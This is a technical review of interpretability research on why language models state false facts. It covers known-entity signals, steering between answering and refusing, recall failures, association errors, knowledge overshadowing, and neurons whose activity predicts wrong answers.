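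The misfire occurred when Haiku was asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, while no known-answer features were active for Batson. Strongly suppressing the known-answer features made Haiku decline the Karpathy question, and activating them made it invent a paper for Batson.

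Haiku stopped making the error when the researchers suppressed the signal, which is direct evidence that the signal contributes to a natural error. But the signal explains only why Haiku answered at all. Karpathy's association with deep learning probably determined which paper it named. The error therefore had at least two causes, and a developer could have removed it either by correcting the signal or by teaching the model what Karpathy wrote.

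Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' natural activity, and some failed. For instance, activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The substitute model also copies Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them, so it would not reveal how familiarity changes attention, one of the effects Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

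Attempts to reproduce the steering have had mixed results. Brzezinka succeeded on a newer and larger model, Gemma-4-12B. The steering direction was the average hidden state for well-known athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Subtracting it at a single layer raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24 per cent to 100 per cent. Adding it cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model then wrote fluent, invented biographies. Random vectors of the same length never produced a refusal and often made the output nonsensical. The experiment covered only athletes, with 42 names in each group, and used the same names to build and test the direction.

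Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, had less success steering Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and about matching real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer onwards. They also found a feature that was active on 88 per cent of the invented cases and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to fifty times did not change how often the model declined to answer.

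The two results on Gemma 2 2B may be compatible. The feature that failed came from layer 22 of 26, while Ferrando and colleagues found that separation scores peaked around layer 9. A change at layer 22 has few later layers through which to affect the answer. Galeone and colleagues also measured an angle of about 83 degrees between a direction that detects invented entities and one that produces refusals. This is not strong evidence that the two are unrelated because, as they acknowledge, such angles do not predict whether a direction can steer a model. Still, a feature can identify unfamiliar names almost perfectly without controlling how the model responds to them.

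### How much of a refusal does steering produce?

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that a model steered to refuse may do so only in its opening words. The study used Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts that were probably in the training text, and 488 about events after the training data was supposed to end. Qwen got 235 right, declined 147 and got 402 wrong.

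The first experiment tested whether a probe could predict, before the model wrote anything, if it would decline or give a wrong answer. On Qwen the probe was right 89 per cent of the time. However, nearly every question about recent events names a year, so a classifier could learn from the prompt alone that "2025" often leads to a refusal. Kazei therefore trained classifiers on only the prompt's words, length, dates, subject area and difficulty category, and counted only the probe's margin over the best of them.

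That margin was 7.4 percentage points on Qwen, 16.3 on Gemma, and 2.2 on Llama, where it was within the noise. When the task was to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, the margin was 2.4 points, also within the noise. So before Qwen answered, its hidden state contained information about whether it would decline, but little about whether it would be right. On two other sets of questions, the margin for correctness was larger on Llama (21 to 25 points) than on Qwen (4 to 10).

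Kazei next looked for directions that would make Qwen decline to answer. One came from the probe. Another was a single sparse autoencoder feature that is active on every refusal, but also on about half of the wrong answers. Qwen's refusals nearly always open with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and Kazei found the third direction by optimising a vector to make such an opening as likely as possible.

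These directions are between 50 and 81 degrees apart, yet adding any of them just before the first word makes Qwen begin its answer as if to decline. The table shows results for questions that Qwen had originally answered wrongly, using an added vector nearly as long as the hidden state. The opening words were tested on 201 questions and the completed refusals on 30.

| Intervention on Qwen3-1.7B | Responses that open like a refusal | Completed refusals |
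|---|---|---|
| Add the probe's direction | 92% | 30% |
| Add the autoencoder feature | 100% | 27% |
| Add the optimised direction | 100% | 30% |
| Force the first word to be "As" | all, by design | 37% |
| Force the first word to be "No" | all, by design | 27% |

For the last two rows, Kazei left the hidden state unchanged, fixed the first word and let the model continue. About one response in three became a refusal, as with the steering. The gap between 27 and 37 per cent is three questions out of 30, so the experiment gives no sign that steering does anything beyond choosing the first word.

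The other two-thirds of the responses went on to give an answer. For example, Qwen's original answer was that Luis Llosa directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, whose director is Jacques Audiard. After the push, its response began cautiously with "as of 2024" but ended with another invented answer, Miguel Ángel Martínez.

Steering in the opposite direction turned 77 per cent of Qwen's refusals into wrong answers at the strongest setting, while 93 per cent of its correct answers stayed correct. The direction therefore seems to affect whether Qwen attempts an answer but not whether it has the fact. The failure to uncover hidden knowledge is only weak evidence for this, though, because all of Qwen's refusals concerned recent events that were probably absent from its training data.

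Steering vectors no longer than Gemma's hidden state turned 30 to 40 per cent of its wrong answers into completed refusals, compared with 3 to 20 per cent for random vectors. Gemma had initially seemed easier to control because a vector about six times as long as the hidden state raised the figure to 87 per cent. Llama gave too few wrong answers about recent events for a clear test.

The same weakness may affect the earlier experiments. Ferrando and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Unfortunately, I don't have access", so they could have counted responses that used the phrase and then answered anyway. In the Batkin case, Lindsey and colleagues traced only the first token of the apology.

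When no experimenter intervenes, the opening of a model's response is a much better guide to whether it will answer or abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the model's score for the likeliest first token of an answer with its score for the likeliest first token of an abstention. Across ten models, the higher score matched what the model went on to do in 97.6 per cent of cases on average. An opening that an experimenter imposes may not reflect what the model is about to do, so steering studies that count openings could overstate how well the known-entity signal controls abstention.

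### Is the default to decline or to answer?

Haiku declines to answer unless a known-entity signal prevents it. Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B instead attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal. All 147 of its refusals concerned recent events, while it wrongly answered 156 questions about earlier facts, 102 of them obscure. The trigger appears to be a date close to the end of the training data rather than an unfamiliar subject.

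Kazei also searched 32,768 features for one that marks false answers the way the feature in the table marks refusals. The features most associated with wrong answers represented topics, phrasing and formatting. If no feature marks false answers, they may be what Qwen's ordinary answering process produces when the fact is missing, rather than a special internal state. But the search was limited. The features came from the base version of Qwen and captured only about half of the variation in the chat version's hidden states, so a marker could exist in the other half.

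The figures from Kazei and Brzezinka don't support the conclusion that large models decline by default and small ones guess.

| Model | Questions | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Recent events it did not get right | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Recent events it did not get right | 37% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Earlier facts it did not get right | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Real Polish people | 52–64% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Real Polish cities | 3% |
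| Qwen3-14B | Real and invented Polish people and cities | 0% |
| Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B (Polish models) | Real and invented Polish people and cities | 0% |

The 3-billion-parameter Llama model declined to answer nearly every question about recent events when it didn't know the answer, while Qwen3-14B never declined in 1,600 answers. Training after pretraining is a more likely explanation than size. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, and Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training examples that encourage refusals. Kazei found no comparable stage in the report on Qwen3.

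Haiku can either refuse or guess. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the format of a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". Its default refusal is therefore part of the assistant role that Anthropic trained it to play. All these models probably guessed originally, since pretraining rewards plausible continuations, and some developers then trained their models to refuse.

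In Gemma 2, unfamiliarity seems to switch refusal on, although Kazei groups the model with Haiku as one that declines by default. Refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues deleted the unknown-entity direction. Strengthening the known-entity feature removed only a few refusals, but it should have removed most of them if familiarity worked by switching off a default refusal. In Haiku, by contrast, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline a question about Jordan. The methods differ too much for a firm comparison, but we should not assume that other models have Haiku's circuit.

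Nguyen and colleagues provide broader evidence that the attempt to answer comes before any move to abstain. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and identified the attention heads and MLP layers that push towards answering or abstaining. These made up about 5 per cent of all components in a typical model. Even in runs where the model abstained, the push towards answering grew through roughly the first 80 per cent of the layers. The push towards abstaining came mostly after that, and on 27 per cent of unanswerable questions it was too weak to stop the model from answering.

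Strengthening the late components by up to three times reduced unwarranted answers from 30 to 20 per cent, but raised unwarranted refusals from 32 to 42 per cent. Even multiplying them by a thousand did not eliminate the unwarranted answers. Nguyen and colleagues found circuits of the same kind in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. However, their questions either had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. The results therefore concern how models handle unanswerable questions in general, and provide little evidence about unfamiliar names.

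None of these steering experiments used an open model with more than 14 billion parameters, and Haiku is now two years old. Some evidence suggests that false familiarity persists in current models. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of invented names. A misfiring known-entity signal could produce this result, but so could a general tendency to say "yes", and the test did not examine the models' internal activity.

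The non-refusing models help distinguish errors caused by a wrong known-entity signal from errors caused by a failure to abstain. In the Karpathy case, Haiku answered because the signal was wrong. Qwen3-14B contained information that usually let Brzezinka's probe distinguish real names from invented ones, but the model did not use it to decline. Correcting the signal could help Haiku but would not help Qwen3-14B, which would first need training that connects the signal to a refusal.

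Even a model that makes this connection may make it only for some kinds of entity. Gemma-4-12B declined more than half the time when asked about real people but almost never when asked about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a cautious policy about biographies. A user who saw it decline to describe an obscure musician might wrongly expect it to decline to describe an obscure town.

### Errors about well-known entities

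Recognising a name is a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular fact about the thing it names. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports wrong answers to 37 to 47 per cent of questions about founding years, but to fewer than 1 per cent of questions about capitals. Its explanation is that writers mention a famous bridge thousands of times but seldom give the year it opened, so every mention makes the name more familiar but only a few help the model learn the date. The gap between recognising names and knowing dates was wider for more prominent entities, so familiarity may be most misleading for the most famous ones.

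Name recognition and factual reliability also develop differently as models grow. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a forerunner of Brzezinka's study, tested four models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The smallest already separated well-known names from invented ones about as well as the measure allowed, so larger models had no room to improve. Factual reliability did not follow the same pattern. Even an excellent familiarity signal in a small model is therefore a poor guide to how often its answers are right.

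A more specific signal could help, and Haiku may have features that provide one. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish features for a known entity from features for a known answer. A known-answer feature that responded to the exact question would be active for Karpathy's profession and inactive for his papers. But some of these features were active when Haiku named the wrong paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features may reflect only an estimate, based on the person named, of whether the model can answer. A good test would compare two questions about the same person, one that the model can answer and one that it can't. The main experiments by Ferrando and colleagues don't make this comparison, because they labelled whole entities as known or unknown.

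Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that differ between right and wrong answers, excluding questions the model declined. The best one, in an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, had an AUROC of only 0.73. In ordinary text it responds to statements that something is unknown, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. This is closer to a signal of doubt about the answer itself, but since the questions included unfamiliar entities, some of the feature's success may still come from familiarity.

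Familiarity signals can also operate when the model's knowledge is false. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a small replication on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended the work beyond English. In Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering worked on this false belief too. A signal that responds to the Eiffel Tower as a familiar subject would not be expected to depend on whether the model places it in Paris or Dubai.

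Some errors involve no unfamiliar name. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B who was Chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, and it answered Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt. It also named Theodore Roosevelt, the 26th president of the United States, as the 27th, instead of William Howard Taft. It assigned the words of these answers an average probability of about 95 per cent. A known-entity signal could at most explain why a model did not decline such questions, and Qwen rarely declines anyway. Explaining why it answered Adenauer instead of Brandt requires examining how it stores and retrieves the fact.

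## Interventions on the steps of fact recall

Geva and colleagues identified three steps of recall (enrich, carry, extract) using prompts that models complete correctly. A wrong answer might come from a failure at one of these steps, or from all three working normally on a misleading association. To tell these apart, researchers have run similar experiments on prompts that models get wrong.

### Two places where recall can fail

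In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed that factual errors have two internal causes. In one, the lower MLP layers supply too little knowledge about the subject. In the other, those layers supply enough, but attention heads in the upper layers fail to select the right attribute.

The study tested three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on about 80,000 prompts of the form "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is". It considered only the most likely capitalised token and counted an error if the right answer did not begin with it. To classify the errors, it converted the output of each MLP layer at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary. It labelled a case an extraction error if the right answer reached the top 1 per cent in at least one layer, and an enrichment error if it never did.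 The right answer also reached the top 1 per cent in the great majority of correct completions.

| Model | Prompts right | Enrichment errors (share of errors) | Extraction errors (share of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-J 6B | 27% | 67% | 33% |

An extraction error under this definition may not be a recall failure. The top 1 per cent of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and many of the prompts ask for a country, a language or a continent. A Swedish-sounding name could put "Sweden" in the top 320 even if the model had stored nothing about the person.

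To test whether these layers cause the errors, Yu and colleagues ran each prompt three times. The first run gave the wrong answer. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's input vectors and kept only the noise that moved the model towards the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but copied in the output of one component from the first run. If that component had contributed to the error, the wrong answer should become more likely again:

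effect of a component = log odds of the wrong answer over the right one after copying − the same log odds before copying

The largest effects came from lower MLP layers at the subject for enrichment errors, and from attention in the upper layers, just before the answer, for extraction errors. The researchers had sorted the errors by reading the MLP outputs and not by these effects, so the difference is evidence that the two groups depend on different components.

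This is weaker evidence that the components are faulty, because the same procedure applied to a correct answer would also pick out the components that carry it. The second run was also truthful only relative to the first. On average, the noise cut the odds in favour of the wrong answer from about 120,000 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so it mostly weakened the wrong answer without making the right one more likely than the wrong one.

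Yu and colleagues also looked for signs that would distinguish the two groups without opening up the model:

| Measure (average of three models) | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Association between subject and right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association between subject and wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Noise samples that failed to put the right answer ahead | 86% | 45% |
| Uncertainty (entropy of the next-token probabilities) | 4.54 | 4.76 |

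The paper measured the association between a subject and an answer by how closely the input vectors of their names align. In extraction errors, the subject was strongly associated with both the right and wrong answers, but more strongly with the wrong one. Noise also changed the wrong answer more easily, which is consistent with the right answer being a close second. Uncertainty is a less dependable sign. The paper describes the model as less certain when it makes enrichment errors, but the paper's own averages show it as slightly more certain.

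Some of the examples suggest that the error categories also include cases caused by ambiguous prompts or wrong answer keys. Llama-2 continued "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April" instead of "Ukraine", which counts as an enrichment error, although a date is a reasonable way to complete the prompt. It correctly continued "Vladmir Nabokov was born in" with "Russia", since Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, but this counts as an extraction error because the answer key has "Germany".

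An earlier version of the paper, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (2024), traced how the two groups of errors arise during training, using 32 checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. It sorted the final model's errors by whether the lower or upper half of the network had the larger effect in the copying test. The lower MLP layers learned to promote the right answer during roughly the first half of pretraining for facts that the final model got right. They did almost the same for errors that depended on upper layers, but came to suppress the right answer for errors that depended on lower layers.

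Upper attention heads began to favour right answers only after the lower MLP layers had matured, and only for facts that the model eventually got right. This order suggests that the model needs to have attributes available before it can select one. But the researchers grouped the facts by whether the model eventually got them right. Some difference in the upper layers was therefore inevitable, because a model whose last layers strongly favour the right answer will usually give it.

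Yu and colleagues then built a fine-tuning method that acts on both steps. It trains the model to promote the right answer in the MLP outputs and to favour it over the wrong answer in the attention outputs. They trained Llama-2 on the correct answers to questions it had got wrong, then tested it on paraphrases. On real Google queries, it answered 48 per cent correctly, compared with 42 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and kept more of its earlier right answers. They did not separate the results by kind of error, so the results cannot show that each kind needs its own repair.

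### Errors that depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how much the wrong answer depends on the subject. They illustrate the idea with "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model that knows nothing about her might complete with "Portland". Almost any name could have produced that guess. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using something it has learned about Obama. The same link could help it to answer other questions about him correctly. (Their example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there, and his universities were elsewhere.)

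Cheang and colleagues wrote 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They chose these attributes partly because models can often guess others from superficial clues. They ran the prompts on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two models of similar size.

For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and compared the next-token probabilities before blocking, P, with those after it, Q. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

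JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing, and grows as the probabilities with and without blocking overlap less. The cut-off was the average JS divergence for correct answers. An error above it is an "associated hallucination", which corresponds to an association error, and an error below it is "unassociated".

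Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Association errors were 16 per cent of all its errors, whereas extraction errors were 78 per cent of Llama-2's errors in the earlier study. The studies used different definitions and questions, so the two figures don't conflict. Neither figure estimates how common a cause of error is in ordinary use.

In separate interventions, Cheang and colleagues then corrupted the subject's hidden states, blocked attention from the subject to the last token across five layers at a time, and corrupted the last token's hidden states. The layers that mattered for correct answers also mattered for association errors. The effects were much weaker for unassociated errors.

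The hidden states followed the same pattern. In the middle layers, the subject's vector was about as long for association errors as for correct answers, but about 5 per cent shorter for unassociated errors. At layer 25, the average similarity between last-token states (where 1 means they point the same way) was about 0.2 among correct answers and among association errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors. When a model retrieves little information about the subject, these states seem to reflect mainly the wording that the prompts share.

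Fame affects which kind of error occurs. Using monthly Wikipedia page views, Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups:

| Subject's popularity | Correct | Association errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Association errors make up about 1 per cent of errors on the least popular subjects and nearly 30 per cent on the most popular. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, association errors will make up a larger share of errors in practice than the overall 16 per cent. Even so, most errors on the most popular subjects did not depend strongly on the subject.

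### Detecting the errors and training the model to refuse

If association errors closely resemble correct answers inside the model, detectors that read its internal state should struggle to separate them. Cheang and colleagues trained and tested detectors on each kind of error separately, always against correct answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3-8B:

| What the detector uses | Association errors | Unassociated errors |
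|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Answer probability and popularity detected association errors no better than guessing. Familiarity signals, such as the known-entity features in Gemma and Haiku, would probably do little better, since the subjects of these errors are mostly familiar. The last token's hidden state was slightly more informative, but not enough to detect these errors reliably. Mistral's scores were similar, at 0.46 to 0.63 for association errors and 0.81 to 0.92 for other errors.

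An overall score would hide this weakness. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.69 on association errors and 0.93 on the rest, its AUROC over all errors would be about 0.89, because only 16 per cent of Llama's errors are association errors.

The same division appeared in refusal tuning, which is further training on examples where the model declines to answer. Cheang and colleagues took 1,000 errors of one kind, replaced the answers with refusals, and added 1,000 correct answers for the model to keep. They then tested the model on 200 new prompts of each type.

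| Refusals (Llama-3-8B) | Trained to refuse unassociated errors | Trained to refuse association errors |
|---|---|---|
| On unassociated errors | 82% | 23.5% |
| On association errors | 28% | 33% |

A model trained on unassociated errors learned to refuse other questions that led to such errors, but it also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, about the same as its refusal rate on questions that led to association errors. The training had taught it to recognise prompts for which it had little relevant information, and prompts that led to association errors were no more likely to look like this than prompts it had answered correctly.

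Even training directly on association errors produced refusals on only a third of new ones. The trial was small, with one pass through 2,000 examples that adjusted only a small set of added weights, and more data might improve the figure. The comparison is still fair, because the same amount of training worked well on the other kind of error.

### Do the labels build in the result?

The labels come from blocking attention to the subject, so attention to the subject is expected to matter more for one group than for the other. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to the tests that corrupt the hidden states of the subject and the last token as independent confirmation. Those tests use different interventions, but they act on the same flow of information, before and after the attention step, so an error that depends heavily on one part of that flow will tend to depend on the rest.

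The selection may also explain some of the detection failures. Blocking the subject shifts the probabilities a lot only if the subject strongly influenced them, which is more likely when the model strongly favours one answer. The labelling would then tend to put confident errors in the association group, and a detector based on confidence will detect these poorly. The cut-off adds to the problem because it divides a continuous measure at the average for correct answers. An error just below it counts as unassociated, even though it may depend on the subject more than many correct answers do.

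Page views are a better check because they come from outside the model. Refusal tuning is also informative because it tests how the model responds to training, not only what its hidden states look like. Deliberately creating association errors and testing whether they behave the same way would address the circularity problem more directly.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, did this with 20,000 invented people. Each had six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise, its value was random. They trained small models from scratch on text about these people, and also added the facts to an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model.

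As ρ rose, the detectors, which included measures of uncertainty, an attention score and a probe on hidden states, became worse at recognising errors. Most were unreliable by ρ = 0.9. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and the models recalled fewer facts about familiar ones. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. In this study, the researchers controlled the strength of the association through the training text, so the way Cheang and colleagues label errors cannot explain the result.

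Confidence fails in this setting because the model has no information that distinguishes the exceptions to a correlation. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and a certain surname suggests that a person was born in Moscow. For a stranger with that surname, "Moscow" is right at least nine times in ten, so high confidence is justified. The model will be just as confident about the tenth person, who was born elsewhere. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for kernel regression, a simpler kind of learning system. When it generalises well, it also becomes confident about unseen cases that fit a strong correlation. A system that only memorises avoids this problem but cannot generalise.

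This example also fits two of the six causes. The model never saw the stranger's birthplace, so the error is a storage failure, but a strong association with the surname, rather than with the person, determines the answer. Some of the association errors that Cheang and colleagues found could be of this type, since blocking the subject's tokens removes both the clues in the name and any knowledge of the person.

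Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in released models, using the SimpleQA questions. They estimated the association between the things named in a question and in the model's answer from Wikipedia:

co-occurrence = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

For two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, every detector got worse as co-occurrence rose, and most were barely better than chance in the highest of five co-occurrence groups. The tests of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 covered only stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers, and both rose with co-occurrence. This part of the study is correlational, but it extends the pattern beyond invented people and small models.

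### When a common fact crowds out a rarer one

Other researchers have focused on competition between facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced the term knowledge overshadowing for cases where one condition in a question outweighs another, so that the model combines true facts into a false answer. For example, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen chat model answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, apparently because "machine learning" outweighed "African".

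Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tried to predict how often this happens. They built sets of statements that share most of their words, such as "Happy New" followed by "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" followed by "Day". One type of statement appears more often than the other. They measured a relative error rate:

R = share of rarer prompts that get the common answer / share of common prompts that get the common answer

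The main cause they varied was the popularity ratio P, the number of common examples for each rare one. Their law is

R = α log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Going from 5:1 to 25:1 therefore adds as much to R as going from 25:1 to 125:1. Similar laws, with their own constants, apply to the number of parameters and to relative length, which is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the one word "singer" distinguishes a prompt of seven words, so the relative length is 7. The formulas can hold only over a limited range, since they rise without limit and an error rate cannot.

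Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to models trained from scratch on strings of random tokens. They used it to predict errors in models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters after fine-tuning on invented facts in ordinary language. On average, the predictions were off by 8 per cent of the actual rate, or about 4 percentage points if the actual rate was 50 per cent. This is a real test because the law was fitted to different data. But the researchers controlled how often each fact appeared in both datasets, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet measure this precisely for natural text. The law therefore can't be used to predict how often a released model will make such errors.

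Whether larger models overshadow more also seems to depend on the stage of training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, followed models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters throughout training on similar artificial data. Overshadowing often rose to nearly 100 per cent early on and later fell to zero. It appeared and disappeared sooner in larger models. Common facts account for most of the training loss at first, so the model learns those. The remaining loss then comes increasingly from the rarer facts, and the model begins to learn these exceptions.

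As overshadowing faded, attention heads that focus on the distinguishing word appeared among the components that mattered for the answer, and some dropped out when it grew worse. In one model, a head in layer 5 passed on information about that word, and the right answer overtook the common one at the same layer. Huang and colleagues also recovered the right answer in a fine-tuned model by removing connections that did not help to distinguish the two prompts. They tested selected prompts, so this shows that the rarer fact can be present when the model gives the common one, but not how often that happens.

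A decoding method by Zhang and colleagues points the same way. It finds the word that the model is neglecting, runs the prompt again without it, and lowers the score of answers that were likely anyway:

adjusted score = log probability with the word − log probability without it

"Yoshua Bengio" would lose most of its advantage, because that answer is likely whether or not the prompt contains "African". On the researchers' own overshadowing questions, the method raised one model's accuracy from 22 to 50 per cent with no further training. It can only reorder answers that were already plausible under the model, so many of the right answers must have been among them. The gain is weaker evidence about errors caused by missing facts, which such a method could not supply.

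Overshadowing and the association errors of Cheang and colleagues may look opposite inside a model. In the Obama example, the subject strongly influences the answer and the model neglects the relation, "born in". In the Bengio example, the model neglects the word that narrows the question. When the neglected word is the subject, blocking attention to it should change very little, so the blocking test would label the error unassociated. A model can therefore give a common but wrong answer by relying on the subject either too much or too little.

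Training can produce the second pattern. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), teaching a model new facts changed how much attention it paid to people's names, and these changes correlated with its later errors. Adding a small amount of familiar material late in training restored the attention and reduced the errors. This remedy might not help a model that already relies too much on the name, and a developer could not tell from confident wrong answers alone which problem a model has.

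### Errors made by the normal process

These results are hard to explain if all errors share one mechanism. When Llama-3-8B guesses an obscure person's father, little information flows from the subject, and a detector or some refusal training can handle the error fairly well. When it follows a strong but misleading association, information flows much as it does in a correct answer, and both remedies largely fail.

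The intervention results also fit poorly with the view that each kind of error has its own mechanism. Nobody has found a component that produces association errors without also affecting correct answers. Yu and colleagues describe the upper attention heads as failing, but heads that select the most strongly linked attribute may be working the same way they do in correct recall. The difference is in the relative strength of the links the model learned.

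A single account could describe every error as a contest between associations, but it would group together cases that need different treatment. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* proposes that errors arise when frequent but false associations outweigh faithful ones. This fits the cases of Obama's birthplace and the African researcher. It can also cover Brenda Johnston, if a fact that the model never learned counts as an association of zero strength. However, Johnston's birthplace has to come from new training text or a search tool, while Obama's may already be in the parameters.

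If association errors use the normal recall process, suppressing that process would remove correct answers too. For instance, weakening the link between Obama and Chicago could damage true answers about his career. A developer could strengthen the link between his birth and Honolulu, but this repairs only one fact at a time. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources, which does not require the model's hidden states to distinguish true associations from false ones.

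## The search for an internal signature that all errors share

If one internal process caused every factual error, all errors should leave a common trace in the model's activity, and a detector trained on some of them should work on the rest. Association errors count against this, since Cheang and colleagues' detectors could barely distinguish them from correct answers. Other researchers have looked for a common trace at a finer scale, down to single units of the network, and one group reports a small set of units that predicts errors on several kinds of question.

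### A few neurons that predict errors

Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from a token's hidden state and multiplies a fixed vector by that number. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that contribute more to wrong answers than to right ones.

They sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. For training, they kept 1,000 questions that a model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times, never declining to answer. This selection excluded errors caused by chance in sampling. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that carry the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not weaken the signal.

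A neuron's activation is a poor measure of its influence, because a large activation can scale a very short vector. Gao and colleagues therefore used a measure called CETT:

contribution of a neuron = length of the vector it adds / length of the layer's whole output

If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.5 and the layer's output has length 10, its contribution is 0.05. They averaged this over the answer tokens and gave the figures for all neurons to a linear classifier, which learned to predict whether the answer was wrong. Its training minimises

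prediction error + λ × sum of the absolute weights

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so the classifier sets most weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons. The researchers also trained the classifier to give low scores to right answers and to all tokens outside the answer. Otherwise it might have picked neurons that respond to any factual claim, or to writing in general. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the "H-neurons". They made up at most 0.035 per cent of a model's neurons, and about nine out of 459,000 in Llama-3.1-8B.

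The table shows how accurately the classifier, trained only on trivia, identified errors on four sets of questions. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The figures in brackets show the accuracy with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Google queries (NQ-Open) | Biomedicine (BioASQ) | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
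| Mistral-Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-neurons transfer moderately well to biomedicine, scoring 7 to 17 points above random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a made-up medicine, they do very well in four models but worse than guessing in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result contradicts Gao and colleagues' statement that the H-neurons beat random ones in every setting. The exception is important because a question about something invented is the clearest case of a missing fact.

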